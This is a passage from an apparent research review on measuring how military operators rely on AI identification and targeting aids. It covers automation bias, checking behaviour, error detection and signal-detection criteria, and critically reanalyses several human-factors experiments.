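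Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the system too much. In the reanalysis, people did rely on it slightly too much, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the system's advice on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have been poor training.

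In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgment added almost nothing to its performance. A simulator study with an aid that much better than its operators would be unlikely to show that human review is worthwhile, however good the training.

The ideal policy is the method's weak point. If every aircraft in a scenario looks different, an analyst can easily inflate R by crediting the ideal decision-maker with knowledge available only in hindsight. Guo and colleagues mainly use such an upper estimate, though they checked their conclusions against a more cautious one that groups similar cases. Scenario designers are better placed to define the ideal policy because they know what evidence they put on the screen.

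The switch rate, RAIR, RSR and Guo and colleagues' two losses all require an answer given before seeing the aid's advice, which operators in the field seldom have to give. Committing to an answer might make people look harder at the aircraft, or defend a reading they would otherwise have dropped. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy between people who predicted before seeing the advice and people who saw it at once. Guo and colleagues doubt that the groups were so similar, because the best scores available to each group differed.

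Where it is impractical to record people's answers before they see the AI's advice, researchers can use the answers of an unaided group instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes the calculation. If 40 per cent of unaided people disagree with the AI about a case, but only 10 per cent of people who see its advice do, the advice has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 75 per cent. Researchers can average these rates separately for correct and incorrect advice. This method does not disturb the task, but it measures a group, so an instructor cannot use it to identify which trainee is too easily persuaded.

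### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues did ask for a first answer in their aircraft identification study. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 West Point cadets they contacted completed the survey, for a little course credit. The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a survey of adults in nine countries that two of the researchers had run in 2022.

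Participants practised on five aircraft with feedback and then identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After their first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues focus on AI advice in the easier rounds, where respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less averse to algorithms.

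The first conclusion holds, but the percentages are easy to misread. They are based on 20 of 516 trials for cadets and 143 of 1,592 for the public, and these totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. (AI advice was given in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets would see it in about 524 of their easier trials, which is close to 516.) When the researchers analysed only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between respondents, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets' rate is still less than half the public's, but both rates are about twice the headline figures.

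The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. The study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it, so those whose first answer already matched the advice are counted as rejecting it. About half the trials should have carried correct advice, which would make the cadets' 229 "rejections" nearly nine in ten of those trials. But cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, so in most of the 229 trials they had probably already given the right answer and kept it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases for this reason.

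Removing them could change the result. The public got only 52 per cent of practice aircraft right, so they probably had many more mistakes for the advice to correct. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets switched in about half of the cases where correct advice contradicted them, and the public in about a fifth. This is rough arithmetic, and the cadets' figure rests on some 30 switches, but it means the near-identical 44 and 45 per cent are not good evidence of equal aversion.

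The study randomised whether each recommendation was correct, so the adviser was wrong about half the time. In a two-choice task, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss and is best ignored, but the cadets had no way to know this. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing, and cadets switched more often for the tested ones (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibration. However, the two kinds of adviser were equally unreliable, so the cadets were responding, reasonably, to the description rather than to performance. The result is also weak evidence of how cadets would use an aid that is nearly always right, where habitually ignoring the advice would cause errors.

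The researchers suggest that West Point's military and AI education may explain the cadets' advantage, but concede that they cannot prove it. Many other differences could also explain it. The cadets were all at one selective American academy, and they were more often male and more often studying science or engineering. They were also much better at the task before any advice appeared. The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, age, sex, beliefs about AI and AI background, but not for nationality or the qualities that get someone into West Point. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI gave the cadets their advantage.

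The regression also can't separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of answering in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little, because the aircraft task hasn't changed and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is fair, but the second is less convincing because they attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. Three more years of seeing such tools make mistakes could have made members of the public more cautious too.

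To show that training had an effect, researchers would have to test cadets before and after a particular course, along with similar cadets who hadn't taken it. Kahn and colleagues tested everyone once, and the education they refer to was general instruction without practice on an aid that fails.

### French pilots and two advisers

The cadets switched about as often for human advice as for AI advice (6.1 against 6.5 per cent). French aircrew who had to choose between the two treated them less equally. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) compared 37 student military pilots with 37 operational fighter pilots and navigators, all men. In a simulated ground-attack mission, each participant saw pairs of satellite images of different places that both matched the target's description. One image came from a soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground and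 the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Participants had five seconds to choose which image to act on, and each made 64 such choices.

The screen gave each adviser's reliability as 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent. Students chose the soldier's image 76 per cent of the time when he was more reliable, and the AI's image 63 per cent of the time when it was more reliable. For operational aircrew, the rates were 89 and 72 per cent. The two images were equally plausible and only the reliability figures gave a reason to prefer one, so the better choice was always the more reliable adviser's image. Both groups therefore lost some accuracy, and they lost more when the more reliable adviser was the AI.

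At equal reliability, students chose the soldier 60 per cent of the time and operational aircrew did so 71 per cent of the time. Marchand and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer human help and that experience strengthens the preference. But only the aircrew's preference was statistically significant, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.08). The aircrew were older and had worked with such soldiers on real missions, so the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of age.

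Marchand and colleagues also report no automation bias. That is true if the term means favouring a machine over a person, but whether pilots accept a machine's mistakes is a separate question. An operator could prefer a human controller and still follow every wrong label from the drone when no controller is available. The researchers deliberately matched the two images in each pair so that participants were equally likely to choose either one, which meant neither image contained a visible error for them to find.

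## Detecting the aid's errors

To test whether operators catch an aid's mistakes, a simulator scenario must include mistakes they could catch and a rule for deciding whether they did. Both numbers in an error detection rate, such as 33 wrong labels rejected out of 55, therefore depend on choices the scenario's designer makes before the session.

### Turning an error into a scored event

Suppose an aid draws boxes around vehicles in drone video and labels a bus "missile launcher". In a simulated scene, the designer knows the label is wrong because they put the bus there. With video from a real flight, someone must establish what each vehicle was before they can identify the aid's errors.

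The error becomes visible only when the picture contains evidence against the label. If the bus's windows don't come into view until second 20, an operator who accepts the label at second 10 may have been hasty but hasn't overlooked anything. The time allowed for detection should therefore start at second 20, and it should end when a correction would no longer help. The rules differ for each kind of error:

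| The aid's error | Visible from | Too late when | Counts as detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed target: no box on a launcher | Launcher in clear view | Launcher leaves the picture | Operator marks it |
| False alarm: a box on a rock | Picture sharp enough to show a rock | Operator passes it on as a target | Operator deletes the box |
| Wrong identification: a bus labelled "launcher" | Windows in view | Operator passes it on as a target | Operator rejects or corrects the label |

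Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used rules like these in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Twenty-three engineering students supervised an aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. When the aid failed to raise an alarm, students had to click an icon to show that they had noticed the fault. Failing to click before a reading passed the outer limit of its range counted as an omission error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, ordering the repair it recommended counted as a commission error.

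Rejections are the easiest response to log, but an operator who rejects labels at random will correctly reject a few by luck. Asking for the correct label as well (such as "bus") removes most of the luck, but penalises someone who rightly doubts the aid's label and can't identify the vehicle. Instructors could instead ask trainees to report every suspected error. This would credit those who notice an error but are too busy to act on it, but it would also remind all trainees that there are errors to find.

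The designer must also decide whether a later correction counts as detecting the error. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, judged a diagnosis by the first repair order a student sent. An operator who accepts a wrong label and retracts it three seconds later has missed the error under a similar rule, but has caught it under one that allows corrections until weapon release.

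Manzey and colleagues also included an unaided group, which any such test should have. In their first experiment, 42 engineering students worked on the life-support task with an aid and 14 worked without one. The aid eventually diagnosed one fault wrongly, and 18 of the 42 followed it. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, which is evidence that the fault was not simply too hard.

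### Misses, false alarms and wrong identifications

Of the 55 wrong labels in the earlier field example, 45 were on friendly aircraft and ten were on enemies. The operator who rejected 33 of them might have caught 32 on friendly aircraft and one on an enemy, or 23 on friendly aircraft and all ten on enemies. The error detection rate is 60 per cent either way, but the operator misses nine mislabelled enemies in the first case and none in the second.

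Experiments suggest that people commonly detect an aid's false alarms much more often than its misses. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor three automated displays at once, which were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is probably because a false alarm draws the operator's attention to the place where the error can be seen, whereas a miss leaves the operator to search for it. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, reported a similar gap among 73 people whose automation failed only twice. The false alarm was caught by 67 per cent of them and the miss by 34 per cent.

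Participants in the 2019 experiment detected about the same share of failures on all three displays, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among them. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people who monitor several automated displays trust them as a single system by default. In Lee and See's terms, such trust has low functional specificity. Dividing attention equally is also inefficient, since a display that is wrong 30 per cent of the time makes six times as many errors as one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time.

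The experiment's flat detection rate doesn't show that trainees who catch errors in an exercise with many failures will catch the same share when errors are scarce. The 95 per cent display appeared alongside two less reliable ones, so participants had constant reminders that automation fails, which someone working only with a very reliable aid would lack.

Wrong advice from an aid seems to do more damage than no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, note that earlier comparisons had confounded the kind of error with how much people expected it. They therefore gave participants in a process-control simulation several trials of perfect advice, followed by a single unexpected failure in which the advice disappeared for one group and was wrong for another. Participants whose advice disappeared took longer but lost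 only a modest amount of diagnostic accuracy, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Silent errors were the troublesome ones for displays, and the apparent reversal here probably depends on whether the operator knows there is something to decide. An operator who is already examining a track can easily see that its label is blank and can identify the aircraft by looking at it. When the aid fails to mark a launcher in a crowded street, the operator has no sign that anything is missing. A test for a targeting aid should therefore distinguish missing labels on objects the operator knows about from missing labels on objects the operator doesn't, and score both separately from wrong labels.

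Skill at catching one kind of error may not extend to another. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made no more omission errors than those who rejected it, although 23 people are too few to rule out a link. Students who had practised with missed alarms did better on the first missed alarm in the test but no better on the wrong diagnosis. Combining both kinds of error into one score could have made this specific improvement look general.

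The aid's errors also change how people treat its later outputs, and the effect again depends on the kind of error. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, a set of slides by Yamani on research for NASA, describes an experiment with aids that were 70 per cent reliable and produced either mainly false alarms or mainly misses. False alarms reduced compliance more than misses did, while misses reduced reliance in the narrow sense more. Trust ratings fell by similar amounts in both cases, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed which behaviour had changed.

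### Checking before accepting

Detection rates require errors, and a good aid supplies few of them. But operators can check every label, right or wrong, and a simulator can record whether they do. The Berlin researchers behind the life-support experiments, who also used the measure to evaluate training, compare what a person looked at with what the person needed to look at:

Verification score = necessary items checked before accepting ÷ all items necessary to verify the label

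The score runs from 0, for no checking, to 1, for a complete check. Suppose an operator needs to see an aircraft's wing taper, wing tip and tail to confirm an "enemy" label, and must click to open a separate window for each. An operator who opens the taper and tail windows, accepts the label and then opens the wing-tip window scores 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67, because the last window was opened too late to count. Opening a fuel gauge would not raise the score, because it isn't needed to confirm the label. An operator who checks two labels completely and a third not at all also averages 0.67, so averages need to be interpreted with care.

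The life-support simulation made checking easy to log because it hid each reading until the student clicked on it, then showed it for only ten seconds. Most targeting displays show the whole aircraft at once. Hiding parts of the aircraft makes checking measurable but also more laborious, so trainees may check less in the simulator than they would on the real console.

Bahner and colleagues found that the score could be a useful early warning. Over the first nine faults of the test, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly, students who later rejected its wrong diagnosis looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who later followed it. Only about six students rejected the wrong diagnosis, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

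The measure was much less informative in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. Students with an aid checked 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings on average, and the score did not distinguish those who followed the wrong diagnosis from those who rejected it. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong.

The researchers suspected that these students had looked without taking anything in, so in their second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted it, five of them after checking everything. Four of those five could not correctly recall the evidence, and three of the four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the reading on their screen had been much lower. Only one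 student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

A low verification score is therefore better evidence than a high one. An operator who never opened the tail window can't have used the tail to check the label, but one who opened all three windows may still have seen what the label led them to expect. Stopping the exercise to ask "What shape was the tail?" would help show whether operators took in what they looked at. But it would interrupt the task and show trainees what the instructor is watching for, so the question is best left until the end, as Manzey and colleagues did.

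How thoroughly people check an aid also depends on the kind of check. Students completed 97.6 per cent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1 per cent when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. The shortfall in these harder cases was greatest among students whose aid carried out repairs by itself, and the steps they skipped were mostly interventions. The equivalent in targeting might be glancing at the image without moving the camera for a second angle. A score that counts both steps equally will understate this problem if most labels need only a glance.

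### Response time and gaze

Response time is even easier to record than clicks, but harder to interpret. Operators may accept a label quickly because they are careless or practised, or slowly because they are checking carefully or distracted by the radio. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading during that fault than students who missed it, although the two groups had spent the same time per reading while the aid was right. The useful sign was this slowdown when the evidence contradicted the aid, which an instructor can observe only if the aid gives a wrong label.

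Eye tracking can record when operators check the aid, even on displays that don't require them to click. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the usual measures as how often and how long people look at the area containing the automation or its task. More looking is supposed to mean less trust, provided that trust in the automation is at stake at that moment. On a targeting display, the aid's box often lies directly over the vehicle, so eye tracking may not distinguish reading the label from checking it against the vehicle.

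*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) provides the main evidence linking gaze to trust. It combines three of the researchers' own experiments, in which an automated system helped people with a monitoring task. Participants who trusted the system's performance more looked at that task less often. Trust based on how the system worked or why it was built showed no such link.

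The influence between trust and looking could run either way. Trust may make people look away, but people who seldom look also see fewer of the system's failures and so have less reason to distrust it. In *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026) found that higher trust in the automation's performance went with less predictable eye movements between displays. They reanalyzed earlier data from Sato and colleagues, so their finding is not independent confirmation.

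A later experiment followed 75 people through three sessions with a signalling system that was 70 per cent reliable. Over time, participants trusted its performance more and looked less at the task it supported. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to autonomy*, suggest that repeated exposure can help people calibrate their trust. This reading is generous, because rising trust counts as better calibration only if trust began too low, and growing complacency would produce the same pattern.

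Attention may not reveal whether a person has noticed an error. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, showed people images with right and wrong labels, supposedly from an AI system, and estimated attention from their judgments of which of two images had appeared first. Wrongly labelled images attracted no more attention than correctly labelled ones, but images that were hard to classify did attract more. If gaze behaves the same way, an operator who stares at an aircraft may be struggling to make out a blurred tail without suspecting that the label is wrong.

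The simulator itself may affect how informative gaze is. *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems* (Johnson and Buczkowski, 2026) reviewed 26 eye-tracking studies of simulator training. Gaze measures correlated with performance at about 0.48 where the simulator preserved the mental demands of the real task, such as uncertainty and information spread over several sources, and at about 0.07 where it largely removed them. The idea is sensible, but the comparison is weak because the researchers classified the simulators themselves and put more than 80 per cent of the studies in the top category, leaving at most five for the two lower ones.

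A simulator should keep the competing tasks that trainees would have on duty. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, both experts and novices monitor automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention. Foroughi and colleagues' participants also caught fewer failures when their workload was high. Trainees who only have to examine labels will probably look more careful than they would be on duty.

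### How much checking is enough

A verification score of 1 is not always the right target. Manzey and colleagues used a task analysis to set their target, separating the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis beyond doubt from those that were only useful. Over time, students opened fewer of the useful readings but kept checking nearly all the necessary ones. If the researchers had used only the longer list, which included the useful readings, they might have mistaken growing efficiency for complacency.

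A task analysis establishes what a full check consists of, but not whether every label deserves one. That depends on how often the label is wrong, how often a check would reveal it, and what else the operator could do with the time. Suppose a full check in the field example takes five seconds and exposes 80 per cent of wrong labels:

| | "Enemy" labels | "Friendly" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 135 | 865 |
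| Wrong labels | 45 | 10 |
| Time to check them all | 11 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Errors caught | 36 | 8 |
| Checking time per error caught | 19 seconds | 9 minutes |

Checking every "enemy" label is worthwhile, but checking every "friendly" label is worthwhile only if letting an enemy pass would do great harm or the operator has little else to do. Checks can also introduce errors. If they led the operator to reject just one in a hundred correct "friendly" labels, they would create about nine false overrides while catching eight errors.

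Ceasing to check "friendly" labels altogether would still be unwise, because the aid's failure rate can change. An enemy may alter the appearance of its aircraft, for example, and occasional checks would let an operator notice the resulting errors. A reasonable norm might be to check every "enemy" label and one "friendly" label in five. An operator who followed this norm exactly would have an average verification score of only 0.31, so instructors should score the two kinds of label separately and compare each score with its own norm.

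Evaluators should also calculate the norm from field conditions. In the simulator version of the example, where each check still takes five seconds, catching an error takes about one minute of checking "friendly" labels or two minutes of checking "enemy" labels. A trainee who learned from the simulator which labels to check would concentrate on "friendly" ones, when the field requires concentrating on "enemy" ones.

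## Signal-detection analysis of an operator working with an aid

An operator can catch more of the aid's errors by becoming more suspicious of every label. In the field example, the operator rejected 33 of the aid's 55 wrong labels and 63 of its 945 right ones. Suppose that after a course the same operator rejects 41 wrong labels and 132 right ones. The error detection rate has risen from 60 to 75 per cent, but the operator has rejected 69 more right labels to catch eight more wrong ones.

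Signal detection theory separates how well the operator tells the two kinds of label apart from how much evidence the operator wants before rejecting a label. By these measures, this operator has only become more willing to reject labels.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Without an aid, an operator sorts aircraft by eye. Plotting how strongly each aircraft resembles an enemy would give two bell curves, one for friendly aircraft and another, further to the right, for enemies. The curves overlap because blur and odd angles can make the two kinds of aircraft look alike. The operator sets a cut-off on this scale and answers "enemy" for every aircraft above it.

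Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, or c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. An analyst can work out both from the hit rate H, which is the share of enemies the operator calls "enemy", and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of friendly aircraft the operator calls "enemy". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

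d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formulas follow from placing the peaks at −d′/2 and +d′/2 and the cut-off at c, which makes z(H) equal to d′/2 − c and z(F) equal to −d′/2 − c. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′, and adding them gives −2c.

An operator who answers "enemy" for 77 per cent of enemies and 23 per cent of friendly aircraft has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means the operator does no better than chance. The value of c is positive when the operator is reluctant to answer "enemy" and negative when the operator does so readily.

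The best criterion depends on how common enemies are and on what each mistake costs. For an aircraft with evidence x, the enemy curve is e^(d′x) times as high as the friendly curve. Multiplying that ratio by the prior odds, the odds before the operator looks, gives the odds that this aircraft is an enemy. The operator should answer "enemy" when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

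c* = (1 ÷ d′) × ln [(P(friendly) ÷ P(enemy)) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

When friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common and the two errors are equally bad, the optimal criterion c* is 0. If firing on a friendly aircraft is three times as bad as letting an enemy pass, c* rises to 0.73 for an operator whose d′ is 1.5. An operator who is reluctant to fire may therefore be weighing the errors correctly, and an evaluator can't call the criterion biased without first stating how bad each error is.

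There are two ways to apply these formulas to an operator with an aid. If the signal is an enemy, d′ measures how well the operator sorts aircraft with the aid's help. If the signal is a wrong label, a hit is a rejected error, a false alarm is a false override, and d′ measures how well the operator tells the aid's errors from its correct outputs. The second analysis applies to the suspicious operator at the start of this section, whose d′ was about 1.75 both before and after the course, while c fell from 0.62 to 0.21.

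### How a label should move the criterion

Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that an operator with an aid uses two criteria, a lenient one after the aid signals a target and a strict one after it doesn't. The ideal operator updates the odds that an aircraft is a target based on the aid's output, then uses the new odds to judge the aircraft. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* sets out the calculation for when misses and false alarms are equally serious.

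Suppose half the aircraft are enemies and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The aid applies the label "enemy" to 90 per cent of enemy aircraft and 10 per cent of friendly ones. The operator's own d′ is 1.5, and their mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. An aircraft labelled "enemy" has a 90 per cent chance of being one, so the odds that it is friendly are 1 to 9. The best criterion is then ln(1/9) ÷ 1.5, or about −1.46. After a "friendly" label the odds reverse, and the best criterion is about +1.46.

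An analyst finds an operator's actual criteria by calculating H and F separately for each label. For example, if the operator answers "enemy" for 89 per cent of the enemies and 40 per cent of the friendly aircraft among those labelled "enemy", c is −0.50. This shift is in the right direction but only a third of the ideal size, so it is under-reliance. A criterion of −2.50 would be over-reliance.

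| Operator | Criterion after "enemy" and "friendly" | Aid's errors caught | Correct labels rejected | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 0 and 0 | 77% | 23% | 77.3% |
| Shifts too little | −0.50 and +0.50 | 60% | 11% | 86.5% |
| Ideal | −1.46 and +1.46 | 24% | 1.3% | 91.2% |
| Shifts too much | −2.50 and +2.50 | 4% | 0.1% | 90.3% |
| Accepts every label | No limit | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

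The ideal operator misses three-quarters of the aid's errors. Catching more would mean rejecting too many correct labels, so a course that raised this operator's error detection rate to 60 per cent without improving their ability to identify aircraft would make them worse at the job. Shifting the decision criterion too little harms performance far more here than shifting it too much. That would change if the operator were better at the task or the aid were worse.

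This analysis can mislead evaluators when an operator's reliance is inconsistent. Suppose an operator accepts half the aid's labels without checking them and ignores the aid on the other half. Their criterion after "enemy" is about −0.75, which looks like steady, moderate under-reliance. However, their d′ among aircraft with the same label falls to about 0.9, well below the 1.5 they achieve alone. Evaluators should therefore also test trainees without the aid for comparison.

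### The operator as a detector of errors

The ideal operator's sensitivity (d′) to enemies rises from 1.5 without the aid to 2.70 with it. When the same answers are analysed as detection of the aid's errors, d′ is 1.5, because the operator can check a label only against their own view of the aircraft. An operator who accepts every label without checking it still sorts aircraft with a d′ of 2.56, all of it due to the aid. A gain in aided d′ is therefore evidence about training only if researchers compare operators who use the same aid.

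Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for this second analysis. They regard reliable error detection as crucial to effective oversight and separate an overseer's sensitivity to errors from the tendency to report them. They extend the idea to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Someone would have to make a similar choice for an aid that recommends strikes.

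In the field example, the operator could improve by changing the criterion or by raising d′. With a d′ of 1.75 and so few aid errors, the best criterion for rejecting a label is about 1.62, well above the operator's actual 0.62. At that criterion the operator would catch only 13 errors but reject only six correct labels, for 952 correct identifications instead of 915. Reaching the 973 achieved by the earlier ideal policy, which relied on the operator's reading in clear air and the aid's in haze, requires a d′ of about 2.8. Advice to override less often could raise the total to 952, but the operator could reach 973 only by learning when the aid fails.

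People can be both poor at telling right advice from wrong and too inclined to reject it. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When an AI system correctly contradicted people's first answer, they adopted its advice 34 per cent of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. Treated as error detection, those averages imply a d′ of only about 0.4 and a strong bias towards rejecting the advice. The AI system was right in roughly 62 per cent of these disagreements, so always accepting its advice would have been more accurate than people's actual decisions, which were correct about 52 per cent of the time.

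An aid can also help operators find its errors by reporting a confidence score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal-detection model to show that a less accurate aid can produce better joint decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence score better distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. This result assumes people use the score.

### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found little sign that people combine an aid's advice with their own judgment efficiently. Its 113 participants, recruited at an Australian university, judged whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. Each person made 100 scored judgments alone and 100 with an aid that they were told in advance was right 93 per cent of the time. After every image, they learned whether they had been right. In two of the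 three experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence.

Participants were right about 84 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the aid, but they would have scored 93 per cent by copying the aid. Neither the strength readings nor awarding points for correct answers made a detectable difference.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven rules for combining two judgments. The table adds the d′ each rule would give in the worked example above, where the operator's d′ is 1.5 and the aid's is 2.56.

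| Rule | d′ in the worked example | People's average d′, compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average both sets of evidence, giving the better judge more weight | 2.97 | 1.00 lower |
| Average both sets of evidence equally | 2.87 | 0.92 lower |
| Shift the criterion ideally after each label | 2.70 | 0.69 lower |
| Answer "enemy" if either judge does | 2.51 | 0.46 lower |
| Leave every decision to the better judge | 2.56 | 0.29 lower |
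| Follow the aid at random, as often as it is right | 2.42 | 0.11 lower |
| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | 1.96 | 0.27 higher |

The first two rules need the aid's graded evidence, so no one who saw only its labels could match their performance. People performed most like someone who follows the aid on a random share of trials equal to its accuracy, which an earlier section described as the wrong goal. They probably weren't doing this deliberately, because their criteria after each label did not fit that rule or any of the others.

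When Bartlett and McCarley let the criteria vary, the best-fitting values were −0.54 after one label and +0.60 after the other, compared with ideal values of −1.19 and +1.19. On this account, people shift in the right direction but only about half as far as they should. A rival account, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, fitted equally well. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the first because the second implies that people have no common tendency. The difference matters for training because someone who shifts a criterion overrides the aid when their own evidence is strong, while someone who defers at random overrides it just as often when their evidence is weak.

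Later work found the same inefficiency with other materials. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated it with a security-screening task. In Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues' *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, people who used a facial recognition system did worse than the system alone. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people worked much less efficiently with an aid than pairs of people did with each other.

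*Leaving money on the table* (2025) varied the aid's reliability and the difficulty of the task among 127 participants. They fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The formula for c* explains both results. If the operator in the worked example had a d′ of 0.75 instead of 1.5, the ideal shift would double to 2.93. With d′ still at 1.5 but an aid with 98 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms, it would be 2.59. Operators who shift only modestly therefore fall further short of the ideal as the aid improves or their own d′ falls.

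Overconfidence is one likely reason operators respond too little to an aid. An operator who thought friendly and enemy aircraft looked twice as distinct as they really do would shift their decision criterion only half as far as they should. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. If the same is true of targeting, showing trainees their own unaided error rate may help more than praising the aid, and a general warning about automation bias could worsen their underreliance.

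The volunteers in the dot experiments judged one image at a time and had no other tasks. A busy operator who barely glances at the aircraft may instead rely too much on the aid. Measuring a trainee's criterion after each label would show whether the trainee relies on the aid too much or too little.

### A rifle-mounted aid

Canadian defence researchers applied this kind of analysis to an aid for infantry. A soldier points a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown", which can mean the target is hostile, neutral or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

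Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested a simulated combat identification aid in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*. The aid's "friend" response was always correct, so participants had good reason to doubt only "unknown" (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019, *Not all information is equal*). The best criterion after "unknown" depends on the share of such targets that are hostile. For a soldier with a d′ of 1.5, it would be about −0.46 if two in three were hostile and −0.92 if four in five were, assuming misses and false alarms are equally serious. Only half the participants were told how reliable "unknown" was.

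The researchers measured reliance by comparing each participant's criterion with the ideal criterion for the conditions. In the project's closing report, *Combat Identification (15au)*, Bryant (2009) wrote that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and that those who learned its true reliability relied on the aid more appropriately.

Participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust in it, and their trust correlated with their reliance, but belief and reliance were not closely related. Bryant infers that trust links the two. That is possible, but these correlations can't establish which came first. It is safer to conclude that a trainee's estimate of an aid's accuracy is a poor substitute for observing when the trainee fires. Telling participants the aid's reliability improved their reliance, which is a little odd given how weakly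 belief and reliance were related. People may act more readily on a figure they have been given than on their own guess.

In the project's second experiment, changes in how participants activated the aid and how it displayed its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance. In the third, reliance was more appropriate when the display combined the aid's answer and its reliability in one element instead of showing them separately. A marking that faded as reliability fell also improved sensitivity. Better display design may therefore produce some of the gains that seem to come from training.

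How well operators rely on an aid also depends on which reliability figures they are given. Du and colleagues gave 60 university students a simulated drone task with an imperfect threat detector. Students who were told how often its alerts and silences were right, or its overall accuracy, relied on it more appropriately and scored higher than those told its hit and correct-rejection rates. Hit rates are hard to use because people must combine them with the target base rate. The more helpful figures already include the base rate, so instructors who disclose how often "enemy" labels are right in a simulator full of enemies will teach the wrong criterion for the field, where enemies are rarer.

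### Aids that raise many false alarms

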